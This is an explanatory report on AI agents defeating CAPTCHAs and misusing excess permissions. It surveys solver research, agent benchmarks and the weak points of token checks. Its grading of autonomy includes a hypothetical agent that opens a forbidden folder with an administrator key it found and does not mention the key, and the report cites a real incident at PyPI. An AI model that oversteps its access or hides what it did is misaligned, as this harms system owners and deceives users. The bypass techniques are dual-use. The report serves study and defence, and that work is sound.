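# AI agents that pass CAPTCHAs and exploit excess permissions without human direction

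## What CAPTCHAs and access controls check, and what "without human direction" means

A CAPTCHA is an automated test that most people can pass and most programs cannot. Websites place one in front of actions that a program could abuse in bulk, such as opening email accounts or buying concert tickets. Access controls limit what each account on a computer system may read, change or run. Designers built both with people and fairly simple, human-written programs in mind. AI agents, which are language models that operate a browser or a terminal step by step, fit neither description well. Some now pass CAPTCHAs, and some find and use permissions that nobody intended them to have, occasionally during an ordinary task. How worrying this is depends on what the barrier was meant to check and what the user had asked the agent to do.

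### A test built on an unsolved problem

In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) use this poll to motivate CAPTCHAs, which are programs that generate and grade tests that most humans pass and current programs fail. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart".

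Nobody can prove that every program will fail a CAPTCHA, because the human brain passes it, and if the brain counts as a program, then a program that passes exists. A CAPTCHA's security instead rests on an unsolved AI problem, an approach borrowed from cryptography. When cryptographers cannot prove a cipher unbreakable, they show that breaking it would also solve a problem that experts have long failed to solve, such as factoring very large numbers. Formally, a test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people pass it with probability above β, and if any program that passes with probability above η would yield a solution to a hard AI problem. "Hard" means only that no current program solves the problem and that the people who work on it agree a solution is difficult to find.

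In the paper's most practical construction, the tester picks an image, distorts it at random, sends it to the visitor and accepts the right label if it arrives in time. Yahoo! used a test like this, with a distorted word as the image. An attacker may know the whole method, including the code and the stock of images, but not the random choices made for each test. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore exclude a test that draws on a secret book, since anyone who got the book could pass without advancing AI.

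They call this a win-win situation because either the test holds and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. They report that Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had already written a program that passed the Yahoo! test about 80% of the time.

That advanced research on text recognition but hardly helped Yahoo!. Researchers benefit when a test is broken, but websites need a steady supply of new problems so that they can replace it. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. They also recognized that AI problems have no equivalent of a longer cryptographic key, so they proposed repeating the test instead. If the best program passes one time in ten, requiring it to pass two tests in a row cuts its chances to one in a hundred.

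Repeating a test can in principle widen any gap between people's and programs' pass rates, including one that favours the program. The number of rounds needed rises with 1/(β − η)², so it grows quickly as the gap closes. If people pass 95 percent of the time and a program 80 percent, a site that demands five passes in a row still admits about a third of the program's attempts and turns away nearly a quarter of the people.

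### What the different tests measure

*CAPTURE* (2025), a benchmark for vision-language models (models that take images and text as input and answer in text), covers 25 sub-types of CAPTCHA under four main types: text, image, game and behaviour. Audio and video CAPTCHAs also exist. These labels describe the tests visitors see, not what passing them shows about the visitor.

Distorted-text CAPTCHAs test character recognition. Photo grids, in which the visitor picks every square with a traffic light, for example, test object recognition. Sliders and jigsaw pieces also test precise movement, because the visitor has to see where the piece belongs and then drag it there. A program can find the right position and still fail to put the piece there accurately. Puzzles in which the visitor restores a scrambled picture also require keeping track of how the picture changes with each move.

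*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from ten such families of puzzle and distinguishes two standards that people usually lump together as "solving a CAPTCHA". The static standard checks only the final answer, while the dynamic standard also requires the record of clicks and drags to fit a genuine attempt at the puzzle.

Commercial providers have looked at such records for years, and some have dropped the puzzle altogether. *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* (Liu, 2018) describes three versions of Google's service. The first required every user to read distorted text. The second used many other signals and let about half of users through with a single click. The third interrupts nobody and gives the website a score from 0.0 (very likely a bot) to 1.0 (very likely a legitimate visitor). Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* documentation suggests starting with a threshold of 0.5 and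 leaves each site to decide how to respond to low scores, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login.

*ThermoCAPTCHA* (Paul, Hossen and Hei, 2026) lists the inputs to such scores as browser metadata, traces of how the visitor uses the page, and device fingerprints, which are combinations of technical details that identify one machine. Behavioural scoring therefore measures how closely a visitor resembles ordinary human traffic. Paul and colleagues point out that it may penalise people with motor impairments, whose movements look unusual. The converse worry is that an agent driving a normal browser on its owner's laptop will show little that the scoring system would flag.

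The newest checks look for something physical. Google Cloud has added a challenge in which the visitor scans a QR code with a phone. Google calls it "AI-resistant", which describes its aim rather than a measured result. According to heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles*, the platform around this challenge is meant to detect AI agents as well, whereas reCAPTCHA only had to tell people from classic bots. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA challenge* that Google is also testing a webcam check that analyses the visitor's hand as it waves or makes other gestures. Visitors who cannot do this get the old visual and audio challenges, so a program that can solve those may be able to avoid the webcam check.

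Paul and colleagues propose a heat camera. Their prototype, developed with 286 thermal images, detected people with 96.70 percent accuracy. All these designs establish that a phone or a warm body is near the machine, but not that a person is operating the browser, since an agent's owner can appear on camera and then leave the agent to browse alone.

### One sign-up, from page load to decision

Paul and colleagues describe the usual sequence of a CAPTCHA check, which can be illustrated by a visitor signing up for a web forum. The forum's sign-up page includes the CAPTCHA provider's script and a public key that identifies the site. When the page loads, the script starts to collect signals and contacts the provider, which may send back a puzzle. The browser returns the behavioural data and the answer to any puzzle. The provider then issues a verification token, a short-lived proof that the visitor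 has passed a check. The browser submits the token with the form, and the forum's server forwards it to the provider with a secret key. The provider replies with a verdict or a score, and the forum's own code opens the account or rejects the request.

A program can get past a CAPTCHA by answering the puzzle correctly, as automated solvers do, or by producing a session whose signals look like a person's. It can also have someone else solve the challenge. CAPTCHA farms relay challenges to low-paid workers and send back the tokens, at $1 to $4 per thousand according to Paul and colleagues. The win-win argument of 2003 doesn't apply to farms, because people solve the challenges and AI makes no progress.

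Providers limit the trade in tokens mainly by making them expire. Google's *Verifying the user's response* says a reCAPTCHA token is valid for two minutes and can be used only once. Cloudflare's *Validate the token* gives tokens from its competing service, Turnstile, five minutes. These are also intended for a single use, but the record that a token has been used takes time to spread through Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare aims to reject at least 99 percent of repeat submissions that arrive five seconds or more after the first.

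Paul and colleagues think the deeper weakness is that nothing ties the token to the machine that obtained it. This slightly overstates the problem for some products. A site can send Cloudflare the visitor's network address with the token, and Cloudflare gives enterprise customers a device identifier. A site that ignores these extras learns only that someone recently passed the check on some machine.

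The last weak point is the forum's own server. Cloudflare tells site owners never to rely on checks in the visitor's browser alone, and to confirm that the token came from the right site and for the right action. Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* treats a mismatched action, such as a token from the home page being used at login, as a sign of falsification. If the forum's code never verifies the token with the provider, or opens the account anyway when the provider fails to respond, an agent can get an account without solving the puzzle. So an agent said to have "passed the CAPTCHA" may have solved a puzzle, looked ordinary enough to see none, or reached a server that did not check.

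### Accounts, permissions and wrong settings

Whoever completes sign-up gets an account, the identity under which a system records what its user does. The account has permissions, such as reading a folder, posting in a channel or restarting a server. The user accesses the account with a credential, such as a password, key or token. At each request, the system checks that the credential is valid and that the account has the necessary permission. It does not check why the request was made or whether a person made it, so a program that presents an administrator's password gets the administrator's access.

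Security engineers therefore try to follow the rule of least privilege, which gives an account only the rights its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. A program that prints monthly invoices should be able to read invoices and use the printer, and little else. Organisations fall short of this for mundane reasons. For example, somebody grants broad rights to get a stuck project moving, and nobody revokes them when the project ends.

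Privilege escalation occurs when an account gains rights beyond those its owner was supposed to have. Sometimes the cause is a misconfiguration, a setting that grants more access than anyone intended even though the software works as designed. For example, an employee might put the salary spreadsheet on a shared drive and share it with "everyone in the company", a mistake the employee can fix by changing the setting. Other times the cause is a vulnerability, a flaw in the software itself. An online shop might display each invoice at a web address that ends in the invoice number, without checking whose invoice it is, so a customer who changes one digit can read a stranger's invoice. Programmers have to change the shop's code to fix this.

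Four kinds of misconfiguration are common. Over-broad administrator rules let an ordinary account run a particular program with full rights. An administrator might write such a rule for the nightly backup and overlook that the backup program can read every file on the machine. Credentials left in files are passwords or keys in scripts, settings or logs that other accounts can read. Exposed management interfaces are control panels for servers or databases that anyone on the network, or at worst anyone on the internet, can open. Over-permissive cloud roles give a program running in a rented data centre access to a company's whole cloud account when it needs only one storage area.

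None of the four requires discovering a new flaw. Reading files thoroughly, as language models do, and trying the obvious next step will often uncover the excess access, which can then be used through normal channels.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces text. An agent is a model that other software runs in a loop. The model observes a screen or terminal, chooses an action, sees the result and acts again. Song and colleagues write one attempt as a sequence of observations and actions, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, ..., o_T, a_T, in which the model chooses each action based on everything before it. In their benchmark, the attempt ends when the agent submits an answer, reaches its limit on actions or runs out of time.

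The loop lets an agent learn from failure within a single task, since a rejected answer or an error message becomes part of the next observation. A CAPTCHA or a "permission denied" message reaches the model in the same form as a menu or a search result, and the model has to choose a next action. The agent might stop, ask its user, or look for another way around. Nothing in the loop indicates that whether the agent may pass the barrier is someone else's decision. Any restraint has to come from the model's training, its instructions, or limits on the account it runs under.

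### Three grades of autonomy

"Without human direction" covers very different situations, and it helps to grade them by what the person asked for.

In an instructed bypass, a person decides to get past a particular barrier and asks an agent to do it. For example, a man might send his browsing agent to a ticket site and write, "There's a CAPTCHA on the login page, solve it and carry on."

In a bypass under an offensive task, a person sets a hacking goal and the agent chooses which barriers to cross. For example, a hospital's security team might give an agent an ordinary account on a test server and tell it to obtain administrator rights. The agent reads through the files, finds a password in an old backup script and logs in with it. The team asked the agent to break in but didn't tell it about the script.

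An unrequested bypass starts from an ordinary task. For example, a sales manager might ask an agent to summarize last quarter's figures, which are in a folder the agent doesn't have permission to open. The agent finds an administrator's key in a settings file, uses it to open the folder and delivers the summary, perhaps without mentioning the key. This is the only grade that is fully without human direction. In an offensive task, a person chooses the goal, and only the agent's method is without human direction.

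Some cases are hard to classify, such as an instruction to "do whatever it takes" or a request to open an account on a site whose sign-up page is widely known to have a CAPTCHA. In doubtful cases, one can ask whether the user could legitimately have passed the barrier in person. The man at the ticket site could have, but the sales manager had no right to the administrator's key and so could not have authorized the agent to use it.

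The grades also need different evidence. Capability is what an agent can do when it tries, so evaluators measure it by telling the agent to try, giving it good tools and counting its successes. A high pass rate (the share of challenges the agent completes) shows that it can pass them under those conditions, but a low rate is weaker evidence that it can't, because better instructions or tools might have raised the rate.

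Propensity is what the agent tends to do without being asked. To measure it, researchers need ordinary tasks in which the agent happens to meet a barrier and has an honest alternative to bypassing it, even if that is only reporting that it cannot finish the task. They also need many runs. If agents carry out a million tasks, meet a barrier in one of every hundred, and bypass it in one of every thousand of those cases, they will make ten unrequested bypasses. A trial of fifty runs would most likely find none.

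Neither measurement can replace the other. An agent that solves nine out of ten CAPTCHAs on command may still always stop and ask when it meets one without being told to solve it. If an agent never crosses a barrier in a simulated office, it may be holding back, or it may not have found a way through. Real incidents, such as the 2026 case involving Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 and the registration checks at PyPI, the public index of Python software, show what an agent did at least once outside the laboratory. Reports of such incidents seldom include how often a similar agent met a similar barrier and left it alone.

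## Experiments with software built to solve CAPTCHAs

Researchers have been writing programs to solve CAPTCHAs, and measuring their success rates, for about as long as CAPTCHAs have existed. All of these experiments are instructed bypasses, in which people choose the barrier, build a tool for it and run it. A high success rate shows that software can solve that type of puzzle, but not that a general-purpose agent would get past it on a live site, where nobody has equipped the agent for the task and the site can check more than the answer.

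Distorted text was the first type of CAPTCHA that software could solve. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) traces the early successes of machine learning against it to 2004, and *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) reports that automated tools solved it with over 99 percent accuracy by 2014. Providers switched to photographs, and researchers built software to solve those too.

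### The "100 percent" result on reCAPTCHA

Google's reCAPTCHA v2 lets some visitors through with a single click and shows the rest a photo grid, which is either nine separate photographs or one photograph cut into 16 squares. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reports that an early deep-learning attack solved 70.78 percent of the image challenges and a later one solved 83.25 percent. Plesner and colleagues further trained YOLOv8, a freely available image-recognition model, on about 14,000 labelled pictures of the 13 kinds of object that Google's puzzles used. They report that their program solved 100 percent of the CAPTCHAs, compared with 68 to 71 percent in previous work, though this comparison leaves out the 83.25 percent result.

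The early figure of 70.78 percent is the share of individual challenges solved, while the 100 percent is the share of sessions passed. A session can include many challenges before reCAPTCHA accepts the visitor. With an empty browser history, the program needed 8.38 challenges on average to pass, and in one session it needed 58. Its first guess at the object in a single photograph was right 82.4 percent of the time. The tests ran on Google's demonstration page and involved no real accounts.

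Browser history, cookies and network address accounted for much of the difference between easy and hard sessions. When Plesner and colleagues loaded the browser with a real user's history and cookies, the average fell from 8.38 challenges to 2.71. When every session came from the same network address, the program passed about 20 times, then faced continuous challenges until the researchers gave up at around 200. The 100 percent success rate therefore applies to sessions that reCAPTCHA could not easily connect with one another, and better image recognition would not help against a site that can connect them.

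Plesner and colleagues also had one person work through the same CAPTCHAs under the same conditions. The person needed an average of 3.50 challenges, compared with 2.71 for the program. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11), and one person is a very small sample.

Searles and colleagues provide a much better human baseline. They recruited 1,400 people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and had them solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs, in the versions that websites use. On reCAPTCHA's photo grids, people took 15 to 26 seconds and got 81 percent right. Searles and colleagues compared them with a program that, according to another paper, took 17.5 seconds and got 85 percent right. On hCaptcha, a rival service that also uses photographs, people took 18 to 32 seconds and got 71 to 81 percent right, while the program took 14.9 seconds and got 98 percent right.

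The comparison is rough, since people and programs did not face the same individual puzzles. Searles and colleagues had no answer key for distorted text, so they counted how often people who saw the same image typed the same thing. Agreement ranged from 50 to 84 percent, but from 73 to 93 percent when they ignored capitalization, so the lower range understates how well people do. Still, people fail often enough that a program can make some mistakes without standing out.

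A program can also make up for weak image recognition by trying again. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) used two free models that had not been trained on CAPTCHAs. Both run on an ordinary laptop and can look for any object by name. One solved 58 percent of the nine-photograph grids, and the other solved 43.5 percent of the 16-square ones. The complete solver, which could retry, still passed 92.6 percent of 500 real reCAPTCHA sessions. Every session used a fresh browser without a Google login, so a trusted account can't explain the result.

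Retries can account for most of this gap. A tool that solves 58 percent of puzzles will succeed at least once in three independent tries 92.6 percent of the time. This matches the measured rate exactly only by coincidence, because the sessions mixed both kinds of grid and could require several puzzles in sequence. Repeating a test keeps programs out only if visitors have to pass every round. If one pass in several tries is enough, even a mediocre solver will usually get through. Comparisons between solvers therefore depend on whether each percentage refers to puzzles or to sessions.

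Sivakorn and Gottlieb report that a commodity AI assistant also defeated reCAPTCHA by following plain-language instructions, without any code. This removes the need for a programmer, though a person still gives the instructions.

### Solving puzzles of a new kind

If a CAPTCHA provider adds tractors to its photographs, a program like the one by Plesner and colleagues can't pick them out unless its classifier has learned that category. If the provider switches to a different puzzle, somebody has to build a new solver. Vision-language models seemed to offer a way around both problems because they can read the instructions.

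In *Oedipus*, Deng, Ou and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Google's Gemini five types of "reasoning" CAPTCHA, such as turning an animal to face the way a finger points or finding the zero that faces the same way as a yellow W. Even when told to work step by step, GPT-4 solved 21.0 percent and Gemini 17.1 percent. Both usually understood the task, but GPT-4 divided each puzzle into an average of 4.4 steps and got only 2.4 of them right, and one wrong step is enough to make the answer wrong.

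The models succeeded 80.8 percent of the time when they searched for objects by one property, such as all the cylinders, but only 25.0 percent of the time when they searched by two or more, such as a red cylinder. Deng and colleagues therefore designed a small formal language in which every search may use only one property. A model writes a plan in this language, a checker rejects any line that breaks the rules, and a model then follows the plan on the image. To solve the puzzle with the W, it finds the zeros, finds the W, works out which way the W faces, and then looks for a zero that faces the same way.

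With GPT-4, this system, Oedipus, solved 63.5 percent of the puzzles across four types, from 37.4 percent for rotation to 80.2 percent for a game of lining up five identical items. It solved 51.3 percent of puzzles from two newer types that had played no part in its design. It took 147 seconds on average and 383 for a rotation puzzle, whereas people tested by Searles and colleagues took 18 to 42 seconds on puzzles from Arkose Labs, which also provided the rotation puzzles. A time limit that few people would notice could therefore stop it. *COGNITION* (2025) criticizes most studies for reporting accuracy but overlooking solving time, retry limits and cost, which determine whether an attack is practical at scale.

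Halligan, the most general of these solvers, treats almost any visual CAPTCHA as a search problem (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, 2025). The instruction gives the objective, and the image defines the search space, which is all the answers a visitor could give. In a slider puzzle, the objective is to fit the piece into the gap, and the search space is every position along the track. In a photo grid, the objective is to choose the squares that contain the bus, and the search space is every possible choice of squares. Halligan then compares candidate answers and keeps the best.

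GPT-4o, a vision-language model, works out the objective from the instruction and describes the image in a standard vocabulary of frames, movable elements and points to click. It then writes a short program that searches for the solution and carries it out. Because the vocabulary is the same for every puzzle, a new type requires a new description but no retraining, and the program written for one puzzle works for others of that type.

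Halligan solved 1,577 of 2,600 challenges of 26 types, or 60.7 percent. The challenges were offline copies, so no live service could react. According to the project website for *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, 47.7 percent of the failures occurred when the model compared candidate answers and chose a wrong one. Another 27.4 percent were near misses, such as a slider a few pixels off or a count off by one, and only 3.6 percent came from misunderstanding the instruction. In *VIPER Strike*, Qi, He and colleagues describe the same weakness in solvers built on language models generally, saying that they reason well enough but struggle with fine visual detail.

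To test Halligan on puzzles its designers had not collected, Teoh and colleagues signed up as a worker at a CAPTCHA farm and had Halligan solve the puzzles. Over 30 days it solved 70.6 percent of previously unseen challenges. Of the 26 puzzle types from the farm, 17 had not been in the benchmark. This is strong evidence that the method works on new puzzles. The farm's customers determined the mix of puzzles, so the higher rate than on the benchmark doesn't mean that puzzles in everyday use are easier.

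The farm's software could also pass on the customer's network address and cookies, so that an answer appeared to come from the visitor who needed it. Someone else supplied the browser session, so Halligan only had to supply the answer. An agent that arrives at a site by itself has to supply both.

Salman and Bicakci cite drops of roughly 15 to 49 percentage points in Halligan's solving rate when noise or advertising banners disturb the image. Halligan's designers say it also has trouble with puzzles that change while it is processing them and puzzles that require specialized knowledge, such as how to read a chess position.

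Salman and Bicakci combined the two approaches. Their program sends each photograph to a fast detector, which takes 4 milliseconds, and calls a vision-language model only when the detector's confidence is low. The program identified 85.4 percent of reCAPTCHA images correctly, but this figure doesn't measure how many sessions it passed. It then trains the detector on the larger model's answers, and the detector typically learned a new kind of object after one or two puzzles.

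This matters because providers might otherwise rely on altering photographs slightly, so that people notice nothing but the detector fails. Such changes cut the detector's accuracy from 83 percent to zero. The vision-language model still got 75 percent right, and retraining the detector on that model's answers brought it back to 65 percent. In a simulated year of monthly changes to the alterations, the detector recovered each time. No real provider took part, and a real one could watch for the period of failure and block the visitor during it. Altered photographs alone would delay such a solver but would not keep it out permanently.

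### One rotation puzzle, solved by a script, by a model and by both

The best tool for solving a CAPTCHA depends on what the visitor has to do, as a small study at Bern University of Applied Sciences illustrates. For *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM*, Fehrensen and Hubler (2026) collected puzzles from darknet sites, which many people visit with tracking protections switched on. In one type, the site cuts a disc out of a photograph and rotates it, and the visitor has to rotate it back. The disc has only eight possible positions, 45 degrees apart, so a random guess is right 12.5 percent of the time.

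A conventional script can solve this puzzle without recognising anything in the photograph. It compares the picture just inside the cut with the picture just outside and calculates the rotation at which they match best. It solved all ten puzzles, taking 0.006 seconds each. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven and took about 67 seconds per puzzle. GPT-4o, by then a two-year-old model, and xAI's Grok 4.20 each solved one.

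The models' written explanations often named the right features to line up, which suggested that their difficulty was in mentally turning the disc. Fehrensen and Hubler therefore tried showing each model all eight positions and asking it to choose one. They also tried giving it the script as a tool. The table gives the number of puzzles solved out of ten.

| Model | Works out the angle | Chooses among eight pictures | Has the script as a tool |
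|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Grok 4.20, no reasoning | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default | 7 | 8 | 8 |

The weaker models submitted the script's answer and scored ten, but Gemini sometimes overrode the script. In one puzzle, the best fit was at about 129 degrees because the site had cut the picture imprecisely, and the script correctly gave the nearest permitted answer, 135. Gemini noticed that the resulting picture was slightly crooked, rejected it, and chose 315 degrees, which was badly wrong. When Fehrensen and Hubler reran the test with the exact angle instead of the rounded one, Gemini accepted every answer.

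Ten puzzles are enough to show that Gemini was not guessing, since guessing would produce seven or more correct answers only about once in 25,000 such trials. But seven out of ten is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent, and even the script's perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as about 70 percent. The script's lead of ten to seven could therefore be luck, although its 11,000-fold advantage in speed is too large to be. One extra puzzle is also too small a difference to show that the script helped Gemini at all. The evidence for the overruling is stronger than the evidence for any of the percentages, because the repeat test identified its cause, but ten puzzles are too few to estimate how often it would happen elsewhere.

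The other two puzzle types produced similar errors. When Grok was asked to click the one ring with a gap, it correctly described a cyan ring in the lower middle of the image but gave coordinates that missed it. In a grid of nine pictures, it recognised the insects but misnumbered the squares, and once answered "10". Turning on its reasoning mode raised its score on the insect grid from one to nine out of ten. For the rings, a script again raised every model's score to ten. A low score for a model on its own may therefore reflect a small, fixable fault, and a site that relies on that fault could lose its protection once somebody adds the right tool.

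The darknet sites rely almost entirely on whether a visitor answers the CAPTCHA correctly. Many of their visitors disable JavaScript, the code that a website runs in the browser, so the sites can't observe mouse movements or time clicks, as Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* points out. Most mainstream sites can collect those signals, and a script that turns a disc in 0.006 seconds doesn't make its browser look like a person's.

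## Benchmarks of general-purpose agents on interactive CAPTCHAs

In a recognition test, a program receives a picture and returns an answer, but an agent on a sign-up page receives a screenshot of the whole page and must operate the page itself. Suppose a visitor must click a duck, an umbrella, a key and a tree, in that order. The agent must find the puzzle among the menus and form fields, click the four icons while keeping track of which ones it has already clicked, and press the submit button. Any mistake fails the puzzle, so an agent that gets each of these six steps right 95 percent of the time will pass only about 74 percent of such puzzles.

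Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Open CaptchaWorld*, point out that designers of web-agent benchmarks usually discard pages with CAPTCHAs because an agent that gets stuck on one can't finish the task being tested. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore little evidence of how the agent would fare at a login page protected by a CAPTCHA. The benchmarks below include CAPTCHAs and instruct the agent to solve them, so they measure whether an agent can bypass a CAPTCHA when told to, not how likely it is to do so on its own.

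### The gap between agents and people in May 2025

Open CaptchaWorld contains 225 puzzles of 20 types, including sliders, jigsaws, counting tasks and icons to click in sequence. Commercial puzzles are not openly licensed, so human designers and GPT-4o made the images. Luo and colleagues left out distorted text and simple photo classification because ordinary recognition programs could already solve them.

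Nine models attempted the puzzles, each running in Browser Use, a program that lets a language model operate a browser. People passed 93.3 percent of the puzzles, while the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, passed 40.0 percent. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each passed 25.0 percent. OpenAI's o1 was the most expensive to run, at $94.60, and passed 5.0 percent.

The gap between agents and humans is real, but the individual scores are imprecise. Each agent attempted every puzzle type once, and eight of the nine scores are multiples of five, which suggests a run of 20 puzzles. If so, o3 solved eight of 20, which is consistent with a true pass rate from 19 to 64 percent. Even 64 percent is far below the human score, but o3's lead over models that solved five of 20 could easily be due to chance.

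Luo and colleagues also counted the steps that each puzzle requires, which they call its reasoning depth. Human annotators put the average at 2.94. For a puzzle like the one with the duck, a person counted three steps, while o3 counted five because it listed memorising the order and checking the page after each click as separate steps. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that models overthink. The evidence is thin because o3 was describing a puzzle using a checklist, and a model that gives a long description does not necessarily act clumsily in the browser.

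The agents may have done worse because of the software they ran in. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *CaptchaArena* that Browser Use often directs a model's actions at numbered page elements instead of points on the screen, which works better for a button than for a spot inside a picture. They cite *MirrorCAPTCHA* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 18 CAPTCHA types, where every agent that ran in Browser Use scored zero on six of them.

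An agent's average score also depends on the mix of puzzles. If every type counts equally, a puzzle that hardly any website uses affects the average as much as a common one. MirrorCAPTCHA therefore weights puzzle types by how often they occur in a sample of 2,095 websites. An agent that fails at half of all puzzle types might still pass most of the CAPTCHAs it meets if it can solve the common ones.

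### Ten kinds of puzzle under harder conditions

The benchmark by Song and colleagues, HLL, is short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification". It covers ten families of puzzle:

- typing out distorted text
- clicking icons in a given order
- clicking objects in a photograph in a given order
- aligning a slider
- placing a jigsaw piece
- choosing the missing patch of an image
- swapping misplaced tiles
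- moving pieces on a board to make five in a row
- solving logic and arithmetic problems
- selecting all pictures of a given category

Eight models took part, with a limit of 20 minutes per puzzle.

On pages containing only the puzzle, average scores ranged from 9.4 percent for Qwen-Max to 90.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Four models transcribed every distorted text correctly. The hardest task was clicking icons in order, on which the models averaged 21.0 percent and Opus scored 55.5 percent. Song and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating recognition with a sequence of actions. But Opus scored 96.5 percent when it had to click objects in a photograph in order, so something about the icons themselves must also have caused trouble.

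Song and colleagues then tested a distraction setting, which places the puzzle in a realistic webpage, in some versions with decoy buttons outside the puzzle. The hard variants keep the page clean but make the puzzle itself more difficult. For example, the slider has a smaller handle and a narrower target, and the tile puzzle has two pairs of tiles to swap instead of one. Only five families have hard variants, and eight have the action checks described below, so each of these conditions needs its own baseline. The table gives average pass rates in percent. The baseline for the hard variants is the mean clean-page score on the same five families.

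| Condition | Families | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pages | 10 | 90.0 | 73.8 | 70.0 |
| Distraction | 10 | 79.2 | 65.8 | 70.4 |
| Clean pages, families with hard variants | 5 | 97.8 | 73.7 | 79.2 |
| Hard variants | 5 | 62.0 | 24.0 | 37.0 |
| Clean pages, families with action checks | 8 | 88.0 | 71.3 | 65.8 |
| Action checks | 8 | 23.8 | 45.0 | 26.3 |

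Distraction hurt performance the least. GPT-5.4's average hardly changed, but its score fell from 61.5 to 26.0 percent on the board puzzle and rose from 68.5 to 100 percent on the slider. There is no obvious reason why a cluttered page would help an agent drag a slider, so differences of a few points between the first two rows are weak evidence of a real effect.

All three models' success rates fell by at least a third on the hard variants. Gemini fell from 92.3 percent to zero on the slider, where a small error in the final position now caused failure. Narrower tolerances might keep agents out, but Song and colleagues report no human scores, so the results don't show how many people they would also keep out.

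### When the actions must support the answer

The action checks apply HLL's dynamic standard, which judges the recorded clicks and drags as well as the answer. Song and colleagues write it as

S = S_static × V.

S_static is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. V is 1 if the record passes the checks for that family of puzzle and 0 otherwise. Because the two are multiplied, a right answer with a faulty record scores 0, the same as a wrong answer.

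The action checks vary by puzzle type. In slider and jigsaw puzzles, the record must show a continuous drag. Puzzles that involve clicking targets in order require enough clicks, and the clicks must not be suspiciously uniform. In picture-selection puzzles, the checks look for an agent that keeps repeating the same wrong choice. In tile and board puzzles, every move must be legal. Distorted text and logic problems have no action checks.

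Opus's score fell the most, from 88.0 to 23.8 percent, and Gemini moved into first place with 45.0 percent. Opus dropped from 96.5 percent to zero on the tiles and from 98.3 to 10.0 percent on the slider, but only from 63.0 to 60.3 percent on the board puzzle. If the models answered equally well with and without the checks, about 27 percent of Opus's correct answers came with an acceptable record, compared with 40 percent for GPT-5.4 and 63 percent for Gemini.

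That condition is doubtful, because multiplying by V can never raise a score, but GPT-5.4 rose from 36.5 to 50.3 percent on the tiles and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 15.3 to 40.0 percent on the missing patch. In those families, the models must have given more right answers with checks than without them. Song and colleagues ran the conditions in separate batches, and something besides the checks evidently differed between them. Opus's fall is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but part of it may have the same unknown cause, so the new ranking of the three models is less certain than it looks.

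It is also unclear what V measures. Song and colleagues wrote the rules themselves and say that HLL does not reproduce the full bot detection of a commercial service. The software that carries out the model's commands may cause a drag to jump across the screen, in which case the model is blamed for a fault in the software. And without human scores, we don't know how many people would fail the same checks.

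HLL's simulated pages also leave out the visitor's network address and browser history, which made a large difference in the experiments by Plesner and colleagues. Opus's success rate on a real site could therefore be higher or lower than 23.8 percent. The checks do show that an agent can reach the right answer in a way that a website could recognise as odd.

### The right letter and the wrong pixel

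Agents fail at different points between reading the instruction and submitting the answer. Song and colleagues sort the failures on clean pages into eight types. An agent may:

- misread distorted text or small visual details
- pick the wrong object from several similar ones
- identify the right object but click in the wrong place
- drag too far or not far enough
- misjudge how the parts of a picture fit together
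- mistake some other part of the page for the puzzle's controls
- lose track of what it has already done
- repeat a failed attempt without changing anything

Weaker models tended to misread the puzzle, and mid-level models often found the target but missed it with the pointer. The strongest models struggled most with puzzles that require clicking in a set order and puzzles that change after each move.

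Zhang and colleagues describe a puzzle in which the visitor must click on the letter y in a computer-generated scene with several objects. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a freely available model trained to operate screens, clicked just beside the letter. The click was inside the smallest rectangle that would enclose the y, but 11 pixels outside the accepted area, which includes a narrow margin around the letter. The first click submits the answer in this type of puzzle, so the model could not correct its mistake. A test of whether the model could identify the y would probably have missed the problem.

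According to Zhang and colleagues, *MCA-Bench* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's predicted clicks with rectangles around the targets and does not have the model work through the puzzle step by step in a live browser. Scoring by rectangle can count clicks outside a target's exact outline as correct. For small targets such as letters, this makes only a modest difference: UI-TARS scored 85.5 percent by the outline and 90.5 percent by the rectangle. The difference was much larger when the task was to click the largest of several irregular regions, where UI-TARS scored 33.0 percent by the outline and 77.5 percent by the rectangle. Random clicks inside the rectangle would have hit the right region 61.6 percent of the time, well above UI-TARS's score by the outline.

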